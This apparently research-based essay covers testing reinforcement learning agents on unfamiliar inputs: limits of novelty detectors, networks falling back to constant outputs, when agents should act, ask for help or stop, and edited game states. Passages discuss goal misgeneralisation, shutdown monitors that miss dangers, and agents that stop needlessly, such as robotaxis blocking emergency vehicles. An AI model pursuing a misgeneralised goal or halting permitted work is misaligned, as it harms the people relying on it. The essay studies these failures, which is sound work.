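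Better engineering may not fix these scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature distance and uncertainty measure the wrong thing. Feature distance measures whether an input has an unusual representation inside the network, and uncertainty measures whether the network's prediction is split between the labels it was trained on. An input can come from a different source without either being true. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has whatever features separate dogs from cats.

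Their experiments show both kinds of mismatch. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of only 0.537. Across 14 larger networks, uncertainty thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 per cent of the new ones. The networks were also uncertain about some images from the training distribution, because photographs that show several objects have more than one correct label.

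Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble doesn't measure how new an input is either. As the amount of familiar training data grows, the networks converge on the same function and disagree less. With a large enough training set, they would agree even on inputs unlike anything they were trained on.

Even a perfect model of the training data does not guarantee the best score for detecting new inputs. Li and colleagues give an example with single numbers in place of images, where training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and new data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true training density is the same at −2 and at 2, so a score based on it treats the two as equally new. But −2 is about 400 times likelier under the training distribution than under the new one. The density score has an AUC of about 0.86, while ranking the inputs from low to high gives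 0.92. Choosing that ranking requires knowing something about the new data, in this case that its values tend to be higher.

This problem is serious for a monitor, which has to detect new inputs without knowing in advance what they will be, but less so for a tester, who already has the new images and usually made them. The classifier that separates training from test images learns from both sets, and Li and colleagues themselves use such a classifier as the upper limit on what feature-based methods could achieve. However, it can't show whether a difference between the sets matters to the task.

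Scores from the agent's own features are also ambiguous. An agent that copes well with new artwork should represent a redrawn frame much like the original, so a low feature distance between the two is desirable. But if the coin has moved, a low distance may mean that the agent ignores the coin. Training a network to be uncertain about unusual images can also make it less accurate. In work by Li and colleagues, this training reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10 per cent.

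### Falling back to a constant

Novelty scores leave open what the network will actually do with a strange input. The common view was that it behaves erratically and with misplaced confidence. Kang and colleagues found something more orderly. As inputs become more out-of-distribution, outputs often approach a single constant, whatever the input is. This constant is close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best output for a network that has to ignore its input:

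f\* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss that training minimises. "Optimal" means only that no other constant has a lower average loss on the training data. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the OCS is the frequency of each label. For a network trained with squared error, it is the average label.

They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text:

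- CIFAR-10, with noise, blur and other corruptions;
- ImageNet, with sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects;
- OfficeHome, with training on product pictures of furniture and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings;
- two sets called BREEDS, one of living things and one of objects, with new subtypes of each class;
- skin lesions, with patients from different countries;
- UTKFace, where the network estimates age from blurred faces;
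- Amazon reviews from new groups of users.

For each one, they plotted the score of the train-or-test classifier against the distance between the network's outputs and the OCS. The distance shrank as the score rose, for both convolutional networks and transformers and under three loss functions. One of those losses trains the network to predict a spread as well as a mean, and the predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

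Each layer multiplies the features from the layer before, φ(x), by a matrix of weights, W, and adds biases, b, which don't depend on the input. In a trained network, the weights respond strongly to a few directions in feature space, and the features of training images lie mostly along those directions. Features of a strange image lie mostly outside them, so the product Wφ(x) is small. The signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that when the signal entering the last layers was exactly zero, the output was close to the OCS. They also proved that a version of this shrinking occurs in simplified deep networks. In that setting, the learned bias depends on the labels of the hardest training examples, so it matches the OCS only if those labels are representative of the rest.

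Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CoinRun policy is trained to imitate an expert that ran right in 70 per cent of frames, jumped in 20 per cent and did something else in 10 per cent, and that the policy's output biases reproduce these frequencies. At the edge of a pit, the image adds 6 to the score for jumping, which multiplies the odds of a jump by e⁶, or about 400, so the policy jumps with probability 0.99. If the frame is so strange that the image adds only a tenth as much, the probability of jumping drops to 0.31 and that of running right rises to 0.60. If the image adds nothing, the probabilities return to 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The policy then probably runs into the pit, although its action probabilities look normal.

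### When the constant is a safe choice

Whether the fallback is any good depends on what the network learned to predict. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which an agent sees a picture from one of ten equally common classes. It earns +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. The best constant estimate for any one class is

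0.1 × (+1) + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

and for abstaining it is 0. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions moved towards these values and the agent abstained more and more. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label and so has a frequency of zero. The two did about equally well on familiar pictures, but the reward predictor pulled ahead as the pictures became stranger.

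The agent is cautious because the penalty for a wrong answer is large. If the penalty were only 0.1, the constant estimate for each class would be 0.1 − 0.09 = +0.01, and the same fallback would make the agent guess.

### Exceptions, and outputs that run away

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to this pattern. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead the network, moved a digit classifier's outputs further from the OCS, even though the train-or-test classifier rated the images as more out-of-distribution. Their features were larger than normal, perhaps because the attack aligns them with the weights. The second exception was in the age estimator. Blurring the faces moved its outputs closer to the OCS, but adding random black and white pixels moved them away, towards older ages. The network may have learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. So a strange image can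 still contain a pattern that the network responds to strongly, and no novelty score can show this in advance.

Outputs can also grow without limit. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network fits a curve with straight pieces and extends the last piece beyond its training data. If it learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3, it continues roughly along the line 6x − 9 above 3. At x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, and the error grows as x increases.

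Rocha and colleagues limit this claim to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation layers (layers that rescale the signal inside the network). They accept Kang and colleagues' finding for image networks, which have high-dimensional inputs and often output probabilities. They consider both behaviours failures to compute the right answer, and think the constant output is in some respects more dangerous because it looks plausible.

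In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single normalisation layer is enough to bound the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, the output is unbounded for some training sets. Small networks behaved the same way in their experiments. Their motivating example is a robot arm whose controller turns camera images into voltages and receives brighter pixels than it did in training.

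Normalisation can't be the full explanation, though, because Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in image networks with and without it. Pixel values also have a maximum, which limits how far a camera image can be from the training data. For a robot policy that outputs motor commands, the concern is a command well outside the normal range, which a tester can check for directly.

### What this predicts for an agent

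| Policy | What training fits | Output if the network falls back to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, separate actions | the expert's recorded actions | the expert's average action frequencies |
| Imitation, continuous actions, squared error | the expert's recorded commands | the average command |
| DQN | value targets that keep moving | one fixed value per action, so always the same action |
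| PPO | no fixed labels | unclear, perhaps the agent's own average action frequencies |

The prediction is clearest for imitation, which is the kind of training Kang and colleagues studied. The average command can be unsafe. If half the drivers in the recordings steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average command is to drive straight into it.

Training by reward complicates matters because a DQN has no fixed labels to average. Its targets come partly from its own value estimates and change throughout training. Even if its estimates settle to constants on inputs far from the training data, the values of different actions are often close together, so a small remaining effect of the image could determine which action the agent chooses.

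The agent also chooses which actions it gets data on, and this can remove the caution seen in the abstention task. Suppose an agent learns that task by trial and error and ends up naming a class only when it is 90 per cent likely to be right. Its average recorded reward for naming a class is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5. This exceeds the 0 for abstaining, so an agent that fell back to this average on inputs far from its training data would guess.

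A value network is reliable only on inputs like those it trained on, and choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick out the network's mistakes, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) explains. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one way of adjusting actions achieved the highest estimated values of all the methods compared but performed poorly, and its actions were the least like those in the training data. Both papers concern unfamiliar actions, however, and an unfamiliar image may have a different effect.

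No one appears to have published a test of whether reward-trained policies fall back to a constant on strange images. Kang and colleagues left imitation, Q-learning and policy-gradient methods (the family that includes PPO) to future work. The indirect evidence is mixed. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a reward-trained policy for choosing video quality sometimes did worse than random choice on unfamiliar network conditions. Erratic behaviour might explain this, but so could a policy stuck on one bad setting.

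If a PPO agent fell back to its average action frequencies on new frames, its entropy should rise. Sedlmeier and colleagues found a weak entropy signal in CoinRun, which supports this only slightly, although new levels from the same generator are a mild change. The Pong results are more suggestive. If copies of a network all approach a similar constant, they should disagree less as frames get stranger. Disagreement did become less informative under heavier blur and pixelation, but it became more informative under noise. The age estimator also fell back to a constant under blur but not under noise, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

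A tester can check a particular agent with little effort by averaging its action probabilities over ordinary play, showing it increasingly altered frames, and measuring how far its action probabilities on each frame are from that average. If the distance shrinks towards zero as the alterations get stronger, the agent is acting more and more like a constant policy, and its choices on the most altered frames are weak evidence of what it is trying to reach.

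## Deciding in advance what the agent should do

Suppose a fault blacks out the lower half of a CoinRun frame and the agent stands still. Testers could reasonably call this either a sensible pause or a failure to play, so the frame tests nothing unless they have decided beforehand what the agent should do. A novelty score can't determine the right response, because two equally strange frames may need opposite responses.

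### Two questions and four responses

For most inputs, a tester can work out what the agent should do by asking whether the image, together with any earlier frames the agent receives, still shows what the agent needs to choose well, and whether the task is still possible.

| | Task still possible | Task no longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows enough | Carry on (new artwork, with every pit edge visible) | Stop or report (a wall seals off the coin) |
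| Image does not show enough | Act cautiously on partial information (the picture freezes for ten steps) | Fall back or ask for help (a robot's camera fails and its box has fallen off the table) |

When only the artwork is new, the input still contains everything that should affect the agent's choice. The agent should therefore do the task, and stopping counts as a failure even though it looks prudent.

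If a wall visibly seals off the coin, the agent gains nothing by continuing to try and may get the character killed. It should stop and, if it can, report the problem. CoinRun has no action for reporting, so a tester might accept any behavior that keeps the character alive.

If the picture freezes in a level that the agent could still finish, the agent should prefer actions that are safe in every state the frozen picture could represent. On flat ground, that means waiting. In mid-air, the character keeps moving whatever the agent does, so the tester might accept any action that doesn't steer the character into the pit.

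When the camera has failed and the box is on the floor, the agent cannot finish the job, however carefully it uses the remaining information. Control should pass to a person or to something that doesn't depend on the camera, such as a simple program that lowers the arm slowly.

In the bottom row, two inputs from different cells can look identical to the agent, pixel for pixel, because the tester knows the latent state and the agent doesn't. It would be unfair to require different actions for them. The tester can instead write one response that suits both, for example to wait for up to ten steps and then fall back. Waiting does little harm if the picture returns, and the fallback covers the case where it doesn't.

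*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, describes an agent that treats degraded images in roughly this way. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. It uses clean images as they are and cleans up lightly corrupted ones. When an image is heavily corrupted, the agent discards it and acts on the world model's prediction instead. The agent treats an image as suspect when the model's error in reconstructing it is five standard deviations from the normal average. On a four-lane road in a driving simulator, this agent scored highest under every type of noise tested.

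For all the methods compared, corrupting more of the frames generally did more damage than corrupting each frame more heavily. Predictions also drift further from the true state the longer an agent relies on them. The expected response to a broken image should therefore depend on how long the fault lasts, because acting on a prediction may be reasonable for half a second but too risky for a minute.

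### Stating a response when nobody knows the best action

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) note in *Can you trust your Agent?* that a reinforcement learning agent usually has no equivalent of a classifier's labels, so testers have no true output to compare with. There are still four common ways for testers to say something about the right answer.

Invariance means that the agent should act the same after a change that doesn't matter. If T redraws a frame o with new artwork, the requirement is

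π(a given T(o)) = π(a given o) for every action a.

Requiring identical action probabilities is too strict, so the tester sets a tolerance on the distance ½ Σₐ |π(a given T(o)) − π(a given o)|. This is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no action has a nonzero probability in both. If new artwork lowers the probability of jumping right from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises the probability of running right by 0.2, the distance is 0.2, which may be harmless on flat ground but not at the edge of a pit.

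A constant policy passes every invariance test perfectly. Each one therefore needs a partner in which the action ought to change.

Equivariance means that the action should change in step with the image. If M mirrors the scene and m swaps left and right in the actions, the requirement is

π(m(a) given M(o)) = π(a given o).

A policy that always runs right fails the mirroring test, but one that always stands still passes, because mirroring doesn't change that action. In CoinRun, the tester has to mirror the latent state and render it again, because flipping the pixels would move the squares that encode the character's speed to the wrong corner, and the square for horizontal speed would still show the old direction. Because the coin was always on the right in training, an agent that fails by running right may be doing what it learned to do, even if it sees the mirrored level perfectly well.

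Both relations compare the agent only with itself, so an agent that is wrong both times passes. A set of acceptable actions gives an outside standard. In the notation of Witty and colleagues, the set for a state s could be

A(s) = {a : q\*(s, a) ≥ v\*(s) − β},

which contains every action that costs at most β compared with the best one. The true q\* is rarely available, but a tester with a simulator can save the state, force each action in turn, let a strong policy finish the episode, and keep the actions that end well. At a pit in CoinRun, jumping and waiting a moment would both be acceptable, and running forward would not.

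A list of forbidden actions requires the least knowledge, since a tester can rule out a dangerous movement without knowing the best one. Such lists suit the outer zone of the domain. They are weak on their own because an agent that never moves takes few forbidden actions.

Some responses also need a deadline. Haider and colleagues measured one using a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a goal. The arm's policy reads 25 numbers about the gripper, the box and the goal instead of an image, but the method would work equally well with a camera. They trained the policy with an ordinary box and then changed the box in five ways. To find the deadline, they replayed each episode in which the arm dropped the box on the floor or from more than 10 cm above the table, freezing the arm one step earlier each time until the drop no longer happened.

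| Change | Successes in 100 | Episodes with a drop | Drops that freezing could prevent | Average notice needed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as big in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere in place of the box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box that moves by itself | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

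An instruction to stop for the heavy box helps only if the arm obeys it about 19 steps before the drop. For the moving box, freezing would have prevented fewer than half the drops, presumably because a box that slides by itself can go over the edge whatever the arm does. Success and safety need separate entries because the arm can drop a box and still deliver it. This happened in at least 12 episodes with the heavy box, where there were 82 successes and 30 episodes with a drop.

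### When to act, ask or abstain

The line between carrying on and stopping depends on what is at stake. Suppose that acting succeeds with probability p and gains G, and otherwise loses L, while abstaining pays 0. Acting is better on average if

pG − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(G + L).

If the reward is +1 for delivering a box and −9 for dropping it, the arm should act only when p is above 0.9. The threshold is 0.8 for the picture-naming task in the previous section, where a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −4.

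Help adds a third option. If it costs c and the helper succeeds with probability h, asking pays hG − (1 − h)L − c. Acting is better than asking if

p > h − c/(G + L).

If a helper succeeds 98 per cent of the time and asking for help carries a penalty of 0.05, the threshold for acting without help is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. An arm that would succeed with probability 0.92 should therefore ask for help.

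| Option | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Act | 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20 |
| Ask | 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 − 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Abstain | 0 |

The arm should ask. If nobody is available, it should act, since 0.92 is above 0.9.

When abstaining causes a loss k, for example because a frozen arm blocks a production line, the threshold for acting falls to (L − k)/(G + L). With k = 3, it falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

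The value of p should come from measured performance on similar inputs, because an agent's own confidence can be badly wrong on unfamiliar ones. For the heavy box, we estimate from the counts above that the arm delivers it without a drop between 52 and 70 times in 100. If a drop counts as a loss of 9, the arm should refuse the box. If the box is full of cushions and a drop counts as a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the arm should carry on, even though the input is just as new.

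Choosing a penalty for asking for help is harder, because the right value varies so much between applications. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) set it as a fraction α of the average reward that an expert earns per step. If an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 points for each step under the expert's control, and handing over the whole episode leaves 5 points. At α = 1, handing it all over leaves about nothing. They score each rule for asking at several values of α, so the tester doesn't have to defend a single penalty.

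### Should an agent shut down whenever an input is new?

Some people who work on AI alignment hope for a simpler answer, the Aligned or Benign Conjecture, which holds that a well-trained agent will not act intelligently in a situation too unfamiliar for it to remain aligned. It might blunder, but it would not skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

The main objection to the conjecture is that an agent's skills and its goal may depend on different parts of the network. A strange input can look familiar to the parts that handle jumping but disrupt the parts that choose the destination. Agents that run competently past a moved coin fit this description, although a defender of the conjecture can reply that these are toy games in which the network simply learned the wrong rule. A trained network carries out the same computation in use as it did in training, so studying its internals might reveal failures,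 but this doesn't guarantee that the computation still directs the agent toward the same goal.

Anyone who doubts the conjecture might prefer a controlled shutdown, in which a simpler controller takes over and stops the machine if an autoencoder's reconstruction error on an input is too high. For example, a factory robot might drop a part, chase it and open an emergency exit. Daylight, open sky and distant buildings look nothing like the factory, so the error jumps and the robot stops.

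However, a new situation can also compress well. Suppose the factory installs a machine with its own AI system. The machine may look like ordinary factory equipment and pass as familiar, even though the robot has never learned how to behave around it. An input can also compress well but to the wrong point, so the robot mistakes one thing for another.

One possible fix is to have the robot predict the next few frames, add up its prediction errors over time, and shut down when the total is unusually high. This would detect a machine that moves in unexpected ways but, like other scores based on prediction error, it would miss a moved coin.

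The rule also stops agents that should carry on. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) define out-of-distribution states as unsafe and switch the agent off when it meets them. Their agent learned Breakout on a black background. To measure novelty, they trained one network to copy the outputs of another, random network on the training frames, and treated large copying errors as a sign of unfamiliar input. With the background at grey level 15, where 0 is black, their rule would switch the agent off at step 50. This input belongs under "carry on" in the four-way table, since the ball, bat and bricks remain visible. The agent may play badly on dark grey, but then its poor play would be the reason to switch it off, rather than the colour.

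Haider and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the robot arm, and their results show that a detector with a high AUC can still be a poor safety monitor. Their three detectors had average AUCs of 0.89 to 0.90 for telling changed episodes from normal ones. They then set each alarm to accept 99 per cent of normal data, and counted a drop as caught only if the alarm came early enough to prevent it. On average, the detectors caught between 52 and 65 per cent of the preventable drops, and raised the alarm in 81 to 85 per cent of the cases that needed none. For the heavy box, even the best detector caught only 43 per cent in time.

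A fair test of a shutdown rule needs inputs that vary novelty and danger separately. New artwork that leaves the game unchanged tests whether the rule stops the agent needlessly, and a familiar-looking scene in which the usual behaviour does harm tests whether the rule stops the agent when it should.

### When training leaves the goal open

Sometimes the image is clear and the task is possible, but the training data don't determine what the task is. Suppose an agent learned to walk through mazes to a red door, which was always the only red object, and is then tested in a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training is compatible with a reward for reaching any door, any red object, or only red doors.

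One proposal is that the agent should act in a way that is compatible with every reward its training allows. The maze has no red door, so a reward for red doors doesn't affect the choice. The agent should visit both the blue door and the red window, in an order that depends on the distances and on how plausible each reward is. Suppose the reward is for doors with probability 0.7 and for red objects with probability 0.3. The door is 5 steps away, the window is 4, and the two are 5 steps apart. If the agent goes to the door first, it reaches the rewarded object after 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 steps on average. If it goes to the window first, it takes 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 steps, so it should go to the door first even though the window is closer.

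Every training episode ended at the red door, so the data are consistent with both a reward for reaching it and a reward for staying beside it. If the episode continues after the agent has visited both objects, the agent should wait at whichever one is more likely to give reward for staying. If each further step there earns less than the last, alternating between the objects may be better. The agent should also be willing to give up some reward to ask which reward function is correct.

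This lets a tester use "visits both" as the expected response without assuming that training settled the goal. The tester should check that one visit doesn't rule out the other. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the level, so an agent would have to go to the far wall first and then come back to the coin to satisfy both "reach the coin" and "reach the far wall".

The proposal is less helpful when an action that is good under one reward is bad under another. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a coffee-making robot that trained only on uncluttered surfaces and now finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. No route satisfies all three possibilities, but only breaking the vase is permanent, so going around it or asking would be acceptable and knocking it over would be forbidden.

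Whether it is fair to fail an agent for a mistake its training data couldn't have prevented depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the robot is safe in kitchens, a broken vase refutes it, even if the training data couldn't have prevented the accident. If the claim is that the robot makes good use of what it learned, the tester should accept any response that was reasonable given that data.

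### How well asking for help works

Plaut argues that agents will always meet unfamiliar situations, so they should learn to recognise them and then ask for help or switch to a safe fallback. Constant supervision would need too many people, and a person may react too slowly to check every action. While waiting for an answer, the agent should do nothing or follow the fallback.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this in CoinRun levels with the coin moved. The helper was a second agent, trained on such levels, that supplied an action whenever the first agent asked. The rules based on action probabilities did better than never asking, but the requests came late. The agent asked mostly at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking at random moments, for the same share of steps, did significantly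 better. Anomaly detectors that used the frame or the agent's internal features did better than the action-based rules, but the best of them only about matched random asking.

The researchers found better rules by training two directly on the moved-coin levels, which no real user could do in advance. The rule based on raw frames made the agent ask on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule based only on the agent's internal features made it ask more often without the coin (13.4 per cent) than with it (6.1 per cent), usually near ledges. This is probably because those features don't represent the coin.

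In a 2026 follow-up that Plaut reports, once the agent asked for help, the helper kept control for the rest of the level. Under one of the two best rules, the agent asked whenever its most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked at random with a fixed chance on every step. More elaborate detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut points out that the step-by-step random rule works only because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun. If touching the far wall killed the character, a late request would be useless. The expected response should therefore specify that the agent asks before passing the coin.

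Results are also weak outside CoinRun. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods of learning when to ask for help across 19 environments, including robot manipulation. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal rule trained on the test conditions. The researchers also offer a way to choose between rules before the real test. The tester trains a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, has the full agent act as its expert, and checks which rule works best for the pair on the training levels.

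Theory suggests that an agent must sometimes ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor at a steady rate forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, in a precise technical sense, the rate of asking can fall towards zero. Plaut also describes a related guarantee that requires the agent to measure exactly how similar two states are. Plaut calls this requirement unrealistic, and no novelty score for images comes close to meeting it.

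Precise instructions about when to stop may help agents that can read them. Plaut reports an experiment in which 12 language models carried out simulated tasks with software tools. Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Listing the situations in which they had to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. These models worked from text, but some robot policies take written instructions along with camera images, so a tester could run the same comparison on them.

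### When stopping does harm

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets and waited for instructions. These cars are far more complex than the agents described here, but their designers also had to decide whether a car should carry on, ask for help or stop.

A Waymo car should treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm and that replies slowed. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all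 of these stops were at dark lights, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the delays this waiting caused. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late to a call after encountering a disabled Waymo car, and another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Stopped cars also held up public transport in seven reported incidents. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but the cars were clearly the cause of these particular delays.

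Each request may have been reasonable for the car that made it, since a short wait does less harm than a collision. But the penalty for asking for help, c in the formula above, rises when many cars ask at once. Suppose ten remote workers each answer two requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes. A test with one car and one dark traffic light would never reveal this delay. Stanford CIS noted that stopped robotaxis also blocked one another, so clearing them may require moving certain cars first.

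Experts drew opposite lessons. According to Mass Transit (2026), William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have cleared the jams if they had not needed confirmation. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wanted regulators to require backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the formula's terms, Riggs would accept a lower threshold for acting, and Cummings would keep c low in an emergency. Waymo now does some of both: it marks areas without power so that cars ask for confirmation less often, and it alerts staff when requests suddenly rise.

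Stopped cars were still a problem in July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reported that month that the mayor had asked for statewide standards after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July.

"Stop" is too vague to be an expected response. The expected response should specify where the agent may stop, for how long, and what it does if its request for help gets no reply. For example, a robotaxi might have to cross the junction or pull over within 30 seconds, and be forbidden to stop in the middle of the junction. If many agents will be in use at the same time, the tester should also run the test with many of them asking for help at once.

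## Choosing inputs that change the situation

After writing down the expected responses, the tester can start making inputs. One way is to change the latent state but not the renderer, so that the agent sees a new situation in the usual visual style. If it then plays badly, unfamiliar artwork can't be the reason.

Off-policy states take less work to produce than unreachable ones, because the tester only has to send the game a different series of actions, while creating an unreachable state requires editing the game itself.

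### Letting someone else play first

Witty and colleagues describe three ways to put an agent into an off-policy state. Each one gives the agent control partway through an episode.

| Method | Before the agent takes over | What the tester needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | the agent plays n steps, then the tester forces k random actions | control over the actions sent to the game | the state is familiar, or the character dies |
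| Human start | a person plays n steps | a playable version, people's time and a way to restore the state | the sample reflects how those people play |
| Agent swap | another trained agent plays n steps | other agents trained on the same game | the other agent plays the same way |

Random actions take little compute and work in large environments, but they may change very little. If the player moves left or right at random along a long straight line, it is back where it started about 25 per cent of the time after 10 moves and about 18 per cent after 20, with only the enemies' positions changed. More random actions take the player further away but also give it more time to die. If it dies before the k actions are over, there is nothing to test. It is worse if the player can no longer win but the episode hasn't ended, as when a CoinRun character is already falling into a pit, because the test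 then records a zero that any agent would get.

To get human starts, Witty and colleagues had four people play 30 games of Amidar each. The researchers picked 75 recordings of more than 1,000 steps and took the state every 100 steps up to step 900, which gives 675 states. The human player survived at least another 100 steps from each state, so none was already hopeless. But long games come from people who were playing well, so the sample leaves out the trouble that weak players get into early.

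Agent swaps, which test one agent on states that another produced, don't require people, but both agents may have learned the same route. Witty and colleagues used five agents with different networks or training, and tested each only on states produced by the others. They chose these agents because they believed the policies differed enough, but they warn that such differences can be hard to measure.

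A tester who can read the latent state can check for both problems. The tester can run the agent normally, record the states it reaches, and discard any candidate that matches one of them. To find lost states, the tester can save each candidate and have a strong player try to survive from it.

### Editing the game

An edit can add or remove an object or change a value such as an enemy's position. Witty and colleagues recommend basing edits on the variation expected when the agent is in use and changing one thing at a time. A starting state taken from human play may differ from the agent's own play in the player's position, the enemies' positions and the filled segments all at once, so a failure there doesn't show which difference caused it.

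To change the situation, a tester must be able to edit the environment's latent state. For an old video game, this means rebuilding it or altering the console's memory while the game runs. Robot simulators usually load their scenes from files that a tester can change, and with a real robot the tester moves the objects by hand.

Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, rebuilt Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a tester can pause a game, change its state and resume. Their experiments show several ways for an edit to mislead:

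- The game may undo it. Amidar's enemies appear to follow a fixed timetable, so an enemy moved next to the player jumps back to its scheduled place at the next step. To test whether an agent avoids enemies, Tosch and colleagues had to give the enemies rules that depend on where they are.
- It may make the game unwinnable. They launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart, and the agent never scored when the launch was horizontal. Breakout has no gravity, so the ball bounces from side to side forever, whoever is playing.
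- The agent may have an easy way out. When the enemies started close to the player in Amidar, the agent did surprisingly well, because it used the button that lets the player jump past them. Without that button, it died quickly unless the enemies followed their usual timetable.
- The score may be too insensitive. In their Space Invaders, random actions do fairly well. They therefore also recorded where the agent stood, and found that it kept to its usual places when they removed two of the three shields.

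The Breakout agent handled most launch angles, including some it may never have seen in training, although its scores varied a lot. With some vertical launches, it stayed under the ball and repeatedly hit it straight back up from the centre of the paddle. This was the agent's failure, because an off-centre hit would have changed the ball's path.

An edit can also test a specific explanation of what an agent is doing. Breakout agents often clear a column of bricks, which lets the ball through to bounce along the top, and some researchers have taken this for a strategy. Tosch and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would open a tunnel, and repeated this with each brick on the board as the one remaining. An agent that aims for tunnels should clear the last brick quickly wherever it is. Instead, the agent hit the ball to the same places whatever the board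 looked like. It cleared the last brick quickly in one column near the centre, was somewhat quicker than usual in a few places to the left of it, and took about equally long everywhere else.

### The Amidar experiments

Witty and colleagues started a trained Amidar agent from the usual position, then from the same position with one of the 88 segments already filled. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude in the second game, even though that game started, if anything, closer to completion.

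Intervenidar is a simulator that closely copies the Atari game Amidar but lets the tester set the filled segments and the positions of the player and enemies. Amidar is deterministic and always starts the same way, so any edit made before the first step puts the agent in a state it can't have seen in training. The main agent tested was a DQN with several later improvements, trained for about 50 million actions, by which time its reward had levelled off.

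Two measurements were taken from each starting state s. Total accumulated reward is the reward the agent collects from s onward, with every increase in the game's score counted as 1. Value estimate error is v̂(s) − v_π(s), the reward the agent predicts minus the reward it gets. An agent that predicts 20 and collects 3 has an error of 17.

A drop in reward could also mean that the edited game offers less reward. To check this, they trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of edit.

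| Edit made before play | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Start the player in a random place, away from enemies | 90% |
| Fill one to four segments that don't touch | 77% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The main agent did worst with segments filled in and with random starting places. It mostly stood still and often died without completing a single segment. Filling four segments removes less than 5 per cent of the board, and the benchmark agents earned 77 and 90 per cent of the baseline in these two conditions, so plenty of reward was available.

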